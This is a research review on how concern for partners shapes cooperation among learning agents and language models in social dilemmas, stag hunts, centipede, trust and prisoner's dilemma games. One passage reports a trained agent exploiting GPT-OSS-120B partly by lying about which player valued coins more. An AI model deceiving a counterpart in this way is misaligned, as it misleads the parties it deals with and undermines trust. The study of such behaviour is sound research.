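Baker tried two grid games, Clean Up and Harvest. In Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Random concern for one another was enough for cooperation in both games, even when everyone could see it without noise, so the evidence that hidden types matter comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma and the team games.

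### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

Prosocial agents are less exposed to exploitation when cooperation is already the best reply to cooperation, as in the stag hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies this game, in which two players can hunt a stag together or forage alone. In the basic version, each player gets 2 if both hunt, and a player that forages always gets 1. The paper varies the payoff for hunting alone, which can be −2, for example.

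A selfish player then hunts only if it expects its partner to do so with probability of at least 3/4. A player with a concern weight of 1 needs only 3/8, because by foraging it could leave its partner to hunt alone. If each player's initial expectation can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the starting points divide as follows:

| | Certain to end in hunting | Certain to end in foraging | Depends on how they learn |
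|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting points that lead to hunting. A designer who cares only about an agent's own payoff may therefore do best to make the agent care about its partner's payoff too. In their simulations of pairs, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

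A single prosocial agent was less effective in larger groups. When five agents were connected only through a central one, making that agent prosocial helped a great deal, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other. In a game where everyone's result depended on the member who worked least, agents coordinated poorly even when all were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that being selfish is better if the partner doesn't adapt enough.

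Baker's repeated dilemma is a stag hunt if the only strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection. Its payoffs of 20, 4, 0 and −2 have the same order as those in a stag hunt, and it has a good and a bad equilibrium. Changing how agents learn can also lead them to the good one. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), ordinary learners reached the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt from 27.0% of starting points, while learners that took account of how their partner was learning reached it from 42.6%, with no change in their concern for each other.

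### Agents that keep their concern

Other researchers make prosocial rewards permanent and ask how much concern a group needs. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent keep a share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. They first trained seven agents selfishly, then increased the sharing until the group did about as well as it could under any amount of sharing. This happened when each agent kept between 29% and 33% of its reward in a version of Harvest and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up.

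Each agent gives away over two-thirds of its reward, but this is split among six others. If s is the share it keeps, its concern weight for each of them is (1 − s)/(6s), which is only between 0.33 and 0.4 in Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. Agents that hadn't first learned selfish habits needed somewhat less sharing to cooperate.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, released in July 2026 but formatted for a 2022 conference, combines altruism with a preference for equal outcomes. If an agent puts weight w on its own expected future rewards x and 1 − w on its partner's, y, its utility is

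u = [w·x^ρ + (1 − w)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and a lower ρ makes unequal outcomes less attractive. In Clean Up, w was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2, so the agents cared more about their partner's rewards than about their own. Fairness limits how far they will sacrifice themselves:

| Own reward, partner's reward | Utility with altruism only (ρ = 1) | Utility with fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
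|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1, 9 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 0, 10 | 7.0 | 1.7 |

Two such agents both cleaned the river in nine of ten training runs when cleaning attempts failed half the time, and in six of ten when attempts always succeeded. Selfish pairs and pairs rewarded for their average payoff never shared the work; one agent cleaned while the other ate. In further tests, stronger altruism increased total cleaning, and a stronger preference for fairness divided it more evenly. In Harvest, altruism mattered more than the preference for fairness. But all the agents had the same fixed preferences, and none met a selfish partner, so the experiments don't show whether they could be exploited.

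All these methods require the other agents' rewards during training, which two companies may be unwilling to share. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives each agent only its own reward and a view of what the others see and do. The agent learns to predict what reward it would have received in another's place, and uses this prediction in its social preference.

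In Clean Up with five agents, the most productive group knew each other's true rewards and wanted the others to do well. It collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member earned nothing and two members did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that disliked inequality and estimated each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning. This combination stopped working when agents could see only part of the map. The estimates are also wrong when agents value things differently, although Mohamed and colleagues still found more equal outcomes when two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others.

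### Hidden strategies instead of hidden concern

Uncertainty about a partner can lead to cooperation without any prosocial rewards. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple program with randomly chosen responses to the previous round, without being told which it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting on each other if they were told who their partner was or trained only with another learner.

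Weis and colleagues trace this to a sequence of steps, each of which they tested separately. An agent trained with varied partners learns to adapt during a game. Another learner can then exploit this adaptation by making cooperation the agent's best reply while taking the larger share for itself. When two agents try to exploit each other this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation. As in Baker's experiments, the agents learned to respond to their partner's behaviour because they had no better source of information about that partner.

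### Learned behaviour and equilibrium

Baker's agents played against copies of themselves and a few fixed programs. These matches show how the agents behave but don't prove that they are in equilibrium, because a strategy that nobody tried might earn more against them. The reciprocal agents don't make the best reply to every partner. Against the program that always cooperates, a selfish agent would earn 4 per round by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

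A stronger test is to freeze an agent and train a new selfish one to exploit it. Piche and colleagues did this with language models trained by *Advantage Alignment*, a method that favours moves that help the partner when the agent has recently done well, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has done badly. The new agent failed to exploit these models and learned to cooperate with them. When trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model without this training, it learned to take more than its share, sometimes by lying about which of the two valued the coins more.

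Even this test can miss a better strategy if the new agent doesn't learn it during training. Results also vary between training runs, and two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. In the altruism and fairness study, pairs rewarded for their average payoff collected only 0.18 apples per step, compared with 0.31 for pairs also rewarded for fairness. The first pairs would have earned more of their own reward by behaving like the second, but they didn't learn to do so.

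## Agents that infer how much a partner cares

The agents in the previous section learned to reciprocate through training, without instructions to estimate how much a partner cared. A designer can instead build an agent that infers this from the partner's moves and acts on the estimate.

### Concern that follows belief

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent of this kind, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. Its utility is

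u = own payoff + B × partner's payoff

where B is the probability it gives to its partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Its concern weight is therefore a belief, which starts at 0.5 and changes with the partner's behaviour. The model also includes selfish agents, and altruists whose concern weight is always 1.

Levine's players also care more about people they believe to be nice, but a Bayesian Reciprocator cares only about agents like itself. Once it is sure that its partner is an altruist, B is zero and it maximizes only its own payoff.

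After each move, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which requires the probability that each type would have made that move. This probability is hard to calculate because whether a reciprocating Alice would help Bob depends on what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that Alice and Bob have seen the same moves and both know it. Bob can then assume that Alice believes about him what an outsider would believe after seeing those moves.

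In the simplest example, one player at a time chooses whether to keep 1 unit or give it up so that the other player gets 3. An agent gives if its concern weight is above 1/3. Suppose that one move in ten is a mistake, and that each player initially believes there is a 50% chance the other is a reciprocator, a 25% chance it is selfish and a 25% chance it is an altruist.

Bob moves first and keeps by mistake. A selfish player would keep 90% of the time and the other two types 10% of the time, so Alice's belief that Bob is a reciprocator falls to

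(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17

If Alice is a reciprocator, this is now her concern weight for Bob. It is below 1/3, so she keeps too. Bob can work this out, so he doesn't conclude from her move that she is selfish. A reciprocator and a selfish player would each keep 90% of the time, and an altruist only 10%, so his belief that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.45/0.70, or 64%. The table compares this with what he would believe in other cases.

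| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps on the first move | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| Gives on the first move | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Keeps after Bob kept | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Gives after Bob kept | 17% | 8% | 75% |

Bob's concern weight is now 0.64, so he gives on his next move. This brings Alice's belief about him back to exactly 50%, and she gives as well. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept copying the first mistake until another mistake broke the pattern.

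In the last row, Alice gives even though Bob kept, and he concludes that she is probably an altruist. His concern for her falls to 0.17 and he keeps again, so she loses his cooperation by forgiving him too early.

### The tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy the types that earn most. In the first set of tournaments, ten players faced a new game each time. One player could pay a random cost to give another a larger benefit, or do nothing. The agent's rivals were selfish agents and altruists. Fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can't play these games, because no option is labeled "cooperate".

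| Conditions | When the Bayesian Reciprocator did best |
|---|---|
| Same partner throughout, 2.5% of moves are errors | At least three rounds |
| Same partner for nine rounds | Error rate below 30% |
| New partner each time, everyone sees every move | Error rates of over 20% still allowed cooperation |
| As above, but observers sometimes misperceive moves | Fewer than 7.5% of observations are wrong |

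Misperceived moves do more damage than mistaken ones. Everyone sees a mistaken move, so the players' beliefs still agree. A player that misperceives a move forms a different belief from the other players but assumes that they share it.

The second set used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with populations of 100. The Bayesian Reciprocator's rivals included constant defection, constant cooperation, tit-for-tat, a more forgiving tit-for-tat, Pavlov, an extortion strategy, and "Forgiver", which punishes a defection once and then cooperates again. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, constant defection was the most common strategy except when errors were rare, games were long or cooperation brought large benefits. The cooperative strategies broke down completely once more than 10% of moves were errors. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added the Bayesian Reciprocator, it became the most common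 strategy under nearly all conditions, and it still did best when 20–30% of moves were errors. Constant defection remained the most common only in the shortest or most error-prone games, or when cooperation brought little benefit.

The Bayesian Reciprocator had a considerable advantage over these rivals because its prior included every type in the tournament. Tit-for-tat doesn't need a list of possible partner types. Varying the prior probability of meeting another reciprocator made little difference, but leaving a rival out of the prior would be a harder test.

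Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also say that the agent's behaviour "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". This is true of the rivals they chose, because none of them can plan to cooperate until near the end and then defect. The selfish agents consider only the current game, and the fixed strategies remember only one round. A selfish agent that plans ahead could fake the behaviour this way, as selfish trustees do in the repeated trust game.

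### "I think that you think"

*Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, 2008) had already modelled players who plan ahead in this way. In each of the game's ten rounds, an investor receives $20 and sends any part of it to a trustee. The trustee receives three times that amount and returns as much as she likes.

The hidden type is how much the trustee dislikes being ahead. She loses β units of utility for each dollar by which her payoff exceeds the investor's. In the last round, she returns money only if β is above 1/2, because returning a dollar costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two. Ray and colleagues set β to 0.3 or 0.7. While she is ahead, these values are equivalent to concern weights of β/(1 − β), or about 0.43 and 2.3.

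To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, the agents use levels of reasoning like those used to explain the centipede game, and each player assumes that its partner is one level below it. A level-0 player here uses a simple rule to learn about its partner from the partner's moves. A level-1 player can therefore predict how its own moves will change a level-0 partner's beliefs, and a level-2 player expects its partner to try to influence it.

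In one simulated game between level-1 players, the investor sends $15 and the trustee returns $30 of the $45 she receives. The investor's belief that she is the cooperative type rises from 50% to about 75%, and he sends all $20 in the second round. But she is actually the less cooperative type, with a β of 0.3. She returns less in later rounds, he cuts his investment, and in rounds 5 and 7 she tries to regain his trust. When both players are level-0, they never build trust.

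The same model can be used to infer the type and levels that best explain a real game. Ray and colleagues did this for about 200 people, in 48 pairs who played anonymously and 54 pairs who had met. They classified 48% of trustees as cooperative in the anonymous games, where investors got back 120% of what they sent, and 30% in the other games, where investors got back 109%. The classification therefore agrees at least roughly with how the trustees treated investors.

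To check the method, they used it to classify 450 artificial games generated with other values of β. It usually identified the trustee correctly as cooperative or uncooperative, but it tended to overestimate her level. Uncooperative trustees at levels 1 and 2 are hard to tell apart because both return a lot early on to encourage investment. The check shows that the method can recover types from games its own model produced. People's true types are unknown, however, and the method has to put someone with a moderate dislike of being ahead into one of two categories.

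Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that cutting off the regress after a few levels gives unstable beliefs and takes a lot of computation. Their own method needs less, but their agents never consider that a partner might be cooperating to mislead them, a possibility that Ray and colleagues' higher-level investors can take into account.

### What a choice reveals

Concern is hard to infer because selfish and prosocial agents often make the same choice. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied choices between two fixed pairs of payoffs, one for the chooser and one for a passive partner. An agent with concern weight α takes an option if the change in its own payoff, plus α times the change in its partner's, is positive. Here are four of the changes they used:

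| Change in own and partner's payoff | Taken if | Selfish (α = 0) | Prosocial (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +4 | α > −0.5 | Takes it | Takes it |
| +4, −2 | α < 2 | Takes it | Takes it |
| −2, +4 | α > 0.5 | Refuses | Takes it |
| +2, −4 | α < 0.5 | Takes it | Refuses |

Neither of the first two choices distinguishes the two agents, although the first seems generous and the second callous. The last two do, but they show only whether α is above or below 0.5. To narrow α down further, an observer needs choices with different trade-offs between the agent's payoff and its partner's.

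Choosers' errors also make altruism harder to infer. Stanley and colleagues simulated observers who watched 24 choices with random payoffs. By the last three rounds, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.95 when choosers were consistent and at 0.80 to 0.84 when they were erratic.

A partner's behaviour may also depend on its current stance. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), an "exploiter" with a trusting stance cooperates 70% of the time, while a "cooperator" with a hostile stance cooperates only 55% of the time. In this model, an observer has to infer both a partner's type and its stance.

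### Discrete types or continuous weights

Most models in game theory allow only a few types of player. Stanley and colleagues asked whether people also think of each other as belonging to a few types. In their study, 83 students watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what each would choose next. One character valued its own and its partner's payoffs equally, one was selfish, one wanted its partner to get less, and one wanted less for itself.

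They then compared models of what the students believed. A model's score is higher (worse) when it gives low probabilities to the predictions the students made.

| Model of the students' beliefs | Score |
|---|---|
| Continuous weights, updated after each choice | 5,811 |
| Best of more than 15,000 sets of discrete types | about 8,470 |
| Continuous weights, never updated | 10,684 |
| Only the latest choice counts | 12,058 |
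| The four true types in their true proportions | 17,381 |

Each student made 160 predictions, so a model that always gave both options a 50% chance would score about 9,200. The best discrete model is only slightly better than that. On average, it gave a probability of about 53% to the student's actual prediction, compared with 65% for the continuous model. (Stanley and colleagues report a score of 13,272 for guessing, which is about what a model would get if it drew a random probability for each prediction.)

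The discrete models had three to six types, chosen from a grid of 25 combinations of weights. The continuous model did about as well with all 25 points as with a much finer grid. Covering the whole range of possible partners therefore seems to matter more than making fine distinctions between them.

The result is about how people form beliefs, and it doesn't prove that an artificial agent should avoid discrete types. The characters came in four types, so someone who knew this would have predicted them very well. The students didn't know, which is presumably why the model that assumed they did fits worst.

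An agent that considers only a few types can misjudge a partner that fits none of them. Suppose a Bayesian Reciprocator that considers only reciprocators, selfish agents and altruists meets a partner with a fixed α of 0.5. In the game where giving up 1 gives the other player 3, this partner always gives, even after the reciprocator has declined to, so the reciprocator will come to treat it as an altruist and exploit it. In games where helping means giving up more than half of what the other player gains, the same partner never helps and appears selfish.

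Strangers may often care little about each other. In a second experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 73 students made choices for each other and predicted each other's choices. The researchers estimated that most students put some weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. That would make α about 0.11, although their formula has separate terms for disliking inequality, which capture some of what a single concern weight would include.

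### When the partner's goals are unknown too

All these observers know what their partner gains from each outcome. If they didn't, they would have to infer both its goals and how much it cares about others. Suppose A cooks whenever it works with B. A may enjoy cooking, or it may cook because B wants the meal. Watching the pair for longer may not show which, but watching A with a new partner might. If A stops cooking when it works with C, who doesn't want the meal, it was probably cooking for B.

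Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a formal version of this idea. Each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others. With one partner, the altruism level is the concern weight. If an observer sees every agent in two groups whose behaviour differs enough, it can work out each agent's altruism level exactly and intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Having one more agent than the game has places for is enough to form these groups.

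In simulations with three players per game, the paper's best method had an error of 0.024 in estimating altruism when it used data from several groups, and 0.352 when it used the same amount of data from one group. On this scale, random guessing scores 1. Another of its methods did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), so extra groups aren't always essential in practice. Two existing methods, which used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

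An agent that means well can do harm if it misreads its partner's goals. Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen in which two of three slightly antisocial chefs worked at a time. The researchers inferred what each chef wanted and replaced one chef with an AI that had a chosen level of altruism. With data from all three pairs, the AI's partner did almost as well as with an AI that knew the chefs' true rewards. When the researchers used one of the existing methods to infer the chefs' goals, making the AI more altruistic didn't help its partner and sometimes made things worse, because the AI was promoting goals its partner didn't have.

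The theorem assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, play close to an equilibrium and are equally altruistic toward every partner. A Bayesian Reciprocator violates the last assumption, since how much it cares about a partner depends on who the partner is. If it stopped cooking for C, that might be because it distrusted C.

### Prediction without concern

An agent that can predict its partner doesn't necessarily cooperate with it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as ways of reducing uncertainty and reaching preferred outcomes. Here, each agent maximises a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, with some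 randomness. Agents that learn about their partner also value moves that would reveal more about it.

Albarracin and colleagues compared selfish agents, selfish agents that learned to predict their partner, and caring agents that also learned to predict their partner. Each pair played 100 rounds. An agent put weight w on its partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own, so α = w/(1 − w). The caring agents had a w of 0.6, which gives an α of 1.5.

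| Pair | Rounds with mutual cooperation | First agent's payoff minus second's, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 0% | – |
| Predicting, predicting | 0% | – |
| Caring, caring | 95% | – |
| Caring, selfish | – | −4.99 |
| Caring, predicting | – | −4.99 |

The first two rows follow from the payoffs. These agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish agent defects whatever it expects its partner to do, so a better prediction can't change its choice.

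Looking further ahead could lead an agent to cooperate, since even a selfish agent can gain by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player when more rounds follow. Albarracin and colleagues found a similar effect in agents with a w of 0.3, which cooperated with tit-for-tat 47% of the time when they looked one round ahead and 95% when they looked two rounds ahead. When two of these agents played each other, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation, because neither responded much to the other's moves.

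Learning about the partner helped agents with moderate concern for each other cooperate. When both had a w of 0.4, mutual cooperation rose from 29% to 53% of rounds. A w of 0.4 is equivalent to an α of 2/3, which is exactly the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator at these payoffs. At a w of 0.7, agents almost always cooperated, with or without learning.

The caring agent loses close to the maximum of 5 per round against selfish partners. It learns to expect defection but keeps cooperating, because its α is fixed at 1.5, far above the 1/4 at which an agent starts to cooperate with defectors at these payoffs. A Bayesian Reciprocator's concern weight would fall as its partner kept defecting, and it would stop cooperating once that weight was below 1/4.

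## Language models given prosocial and selfish roles

Albarracin and colleagues could set an agent's concern weight because it was a number in the agent's utility function. A language model has no such number, so a developer usually describes its role in the prompt. The type model fits such an agent only if the role changes its choices as a concern weight would and the agent keeps to the role from one game to the next.

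### Setting an orientation in the prompt

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to make choices in two six-move centipede games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its smaller Mini and Nano versions and the older GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, all with reasoning switched off.

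The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. A player who takes gets three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody takes, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" game and 140 points in the "fair-end" game. For each move, the researchers told the model that both players had passed so far and recorded the probability that it would take, so the models never played against an opponent.

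To give a model an orientation, the researchers used real people's answers to the six questions in the standard test of social value orientation. The prompt listed one person's six choices, the resulting angle and the matching label, and told the model to act accordingly. They did this for 56 sets of answers and weighted the results by how common each set was.

Without an orientation, the models differed widely. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma took on most moves. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third move on. Most models made similar choices whichever ending they faced. By contrast, in the experiment that supplied the human data, *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), the chance of an equal split led participants to look beyond their own interest.

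When models were given an orientation, they took less often at higher angles on every move except the last one of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing. The table compares 0° with 35°, one of the most common scores in the human sample. The percentages come from curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to the choices of all eight models.

| Move | α needed to pass if the partner takes next | Zero-end: takes at 0° | Zero-end: takes at 35° | Fair-end: takes at 0° | Fair-end: takes at 35° |
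|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 33% | 15% | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 61% | 38% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 79% | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 66% | 58% | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 87% | 77% | 81% | 46% |
| 6 | 0.50 (fair-end only) | 90% | 92% | 59% | 34% |

In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where the pot doubles, passing required a concern weight of 2/7 at every move. Here the pot grows by a fixed amount, so passing requires more concern as the game goes on. The models mostly follow this pattern and take more often at later moves.

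The models follow their assigned roles only loosely. An angle of 35° means α = 0.70, and an agent with that weight would pass at every move in the table except the last one of the zero-end game. Models given 35° took at the fifth move 77% of the time in one game and 46% in the other. A selfish agent would always take at the fifth move, because it gets 150 by taking and at most 140 by passing, but models given 0° sometimes passed. Passing at the first move makes more sense, because even a selfish agent gains by it if its partner will pass next with a probability of at least 1/7.

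The fair ending made a large difference to models with the prosocial angle and little to those at 0°, at least until the last move. This fits the formula. If the first player expects its partner to accept the equal split, passing at the fifth move lowers its own payoff from 150 to 140 and raises its partner's from 50 to 140. Any α above 1/9 makes passing worthwhile, but a selfish player still takes.

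Giving the models orientations also made them play more like people. The average gap between a model's chance of taking at a given move and the human participants' chance fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The gaps are still large. A program that takes with probability 0.5 at every move matches people better than six of the eight models in the zero-end game and three of the eight in the fair-end game.

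GPT-5.4 Mini had the best match in the fair-end game but usually failed a comprehension test on the rules, so a good match doesn't show that a model has weighed the payoffs. In half of the prompts, the model had to predict what a person with the given answers would do instead of choosing for itself, and the results were broadly similar. The models may simply have learned how prosocial people tend to behave.

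An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), also gave each model player an angle, in Port of Mars, a game in which players trade with each other and can invest in a shared system. Players with selfish angles proposed trades that favoured themselves far more often than players with prosocial angles did.

### People who met selfish, cooperative and fair agents

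Whether a role makes an agent's partner cooperate is a separate question. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested this with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 80, 70, 40 and 10, meeting a new partner every time. Before choosing, the two players sent each other two messages each. Some students played with other students and some with agents based on GPT-4, which had one of three roles:

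- The cooperative agent wanted to maximize its partner's payoff as well as its own.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent cared about both payoffs and about fairness, but put itself first.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines, and the rest knew only that a partner might be either. In both conditions, students cooperated about as often with fair agents as with other students, and significantly less often with cooperative and selfish agents. Students who knew whether a partner was human or a machine cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with cooperative agents than with humans, and 0.97 less with selfish agents.

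The cooperative agents cooperated almost all the time and kept their promises. Fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. If each student had a fixed concern weight, the cooperative agents should have done better. Fear (P − S = 30) exceeds greed (T − R = 10) in this game, and a student who expects cooperation with probability q should cooperate if

α ≥ (3 − 2q)/(4 + 2q)

This threshold is 1/6 when the partner is certain to cooperate and 1/4 when q is 0.8. People should therefore cooperate more with a more reliable partner, even if they care only a little about cooperation.

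So the students' concern must have depended on their partner's type. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Bayesian Reciprocator similarly cares about other reciprocators and exploits anyone it takes for an unconditional altruist. The students' guesses about one another also suggest this. Those who met fair agents expected the most cooperation from other students in their position, while those who met cooperative agents were split between expecting others to exploit the agents and expecting others to reciprocate. These guesses were also the best predictor of how often a student cooperated. However, the students made them after playing, so some may have assumed that others had acted as they did.

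Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agents' success to their readiness to stop cooperating when a partner doesn't reciprocate. They also report that students cooperated most when agents broke promises occasionally, and less when agents never broke them or broke them often. But that result combines all three roles, which also differed in other ways. Testing the explanation would require agents with the same role and message style that differed only in how they treated unreliable partners.

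The result still counts against unconditional prosociality. Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likable than humans, and rated their messages as clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'. A student who exploited a cooperative agent gained only 10 points while the agent lost 60, but many did it anyway. Developers who want people to cooperate with an agent may therefore do better to have it give some weight to its own payoff. However, the evidence comes from students and from GPT-4, which is now an old model. The researchers found similar behaviour in three newer models that played the same roles, but they tested these models only in games between agents, not with people.

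### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Institutions can also support cooperation between agents that don't care about each other. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several institutions using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other.

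Every prompt told the model to maximize its own points, which amounts to giving it a selfish role. With no institution in place, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Since they were following instructions, their defection is weak evidence of how much concern for the other players they would have shown without those instructions.

Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round and saw part of each new partner's record. *Mediation* let a player hand its choice to a program whose rules everyone could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the program can cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does, so nobody risks exploitation by using it. *Contracts* let players agree on payments tied to their moves. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, requiring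 a defector to pay its partner 2 points makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everybody defects and 100% means everybody cooperates. In the last column, models that earn more have gradually replaced those that earn less.

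| Institution | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, also records of the partner's past partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these institutions. Where the game repeats, the proof assumes that further rounds are likely enough, and for reputation it also assumes that players see the longer records. The differences must therefore come from how the models played. Mediation and contracts are the least demanding, because a player doesn't need to judge its partner's character once a good rule is in force. With reputation, a player does need to judge its partner, and the models did this badly. They cooperated less when they could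 see further back or when another round was more likely, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. This conflicts with the reputation argument. In the repeated trust game, selfish trustees never honour trust more often than prosocial ones, so seeing a trustee honour trust cannot lower the belief that the trustee is prosocial. Kreps and Wilson ruled out equilibria in which a good act damages a reputation, but these models acted as if cooperating had damaged their partners' reputations.

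A less puzzling explanation may be that a model becomes wary of everyone after meeting several defectors. Partners lack a record only in the first round, before the model has met any defectors. An experiment could separate the two explanations by introducing newcomers halfway through.

Players still have some reason to build a good record despite this finding. Models defected between 80% and 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so a cooperator can benefit if later partners treat it sufficiently better than that. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point, and a partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Each act stays on the record for three rounds, of which about 1.95 take place on average. Cooperating therefore benefits a player if it makes each later partner at least 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate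 than defecting would.

The reputation argument also assumes that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best reply. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models come close to updating this way but not to choosing the best reply. In Kang's model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its partner at random, in proportion to how likely it believes each one is, and plays the best reply to that hypothesis. If an agent has a trust threshold of 1/2 and believes its partner will honour trust with probability 0.3, it trusts 30% of the time, whereas a standard game-theoretic player with the same belief would never trust. The two behave more alike as evidence accumulates and the belief approaches 0 or 1.

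Kang proves that, under certain conditions, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. One condition is that their initial beliefs don't rule out what their partners do. The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and constant defection is one possibility. The result also applies to long-run play, while a game in CoopEval lasts five rounds on average.

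### Measuring a model's concern weight

Researchers can offer a model trades to find out how prosocial it is toward a partner without telling it to be prosocial. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) used this method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The prompt told each model that it was one of many on a platform, had to earn credits to pay its running costs, and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero.

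In one test, the model chose between 40 credits for its partner and 40β credits for itself. Its concern weight is the value of β at which it is equally likely to choose either, since one credit for its partner is then worth β credits of its own. However, the partner could spend the credits later, so a model might give them away because it expects something in return.

Perrault and Wilder therefore also used tasks, which a partner can't save or pass on. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up credits to label data instead of tutoring, so they asked whether it would give up labelling tasks to get its partner more of them. If it gives up one so that its partner gets two, its α is at least 1/2. If it does so only when its partner gets four, its α is between 1/4 and 1/2. This assumes that each task matters equally and that the model thinks its partner also prefers labelling. The prompt didn't specify the partner's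 preference, so a model might have refused to trade because it was unsure what its partner wanted.

A further check varied who would see the choice. In the baseline condition, the partner would not learn about it, but in the public condition, future partners would. A model that gives more in public is probably protecting its reputation, while concern for the partner should lead it to give in private too.

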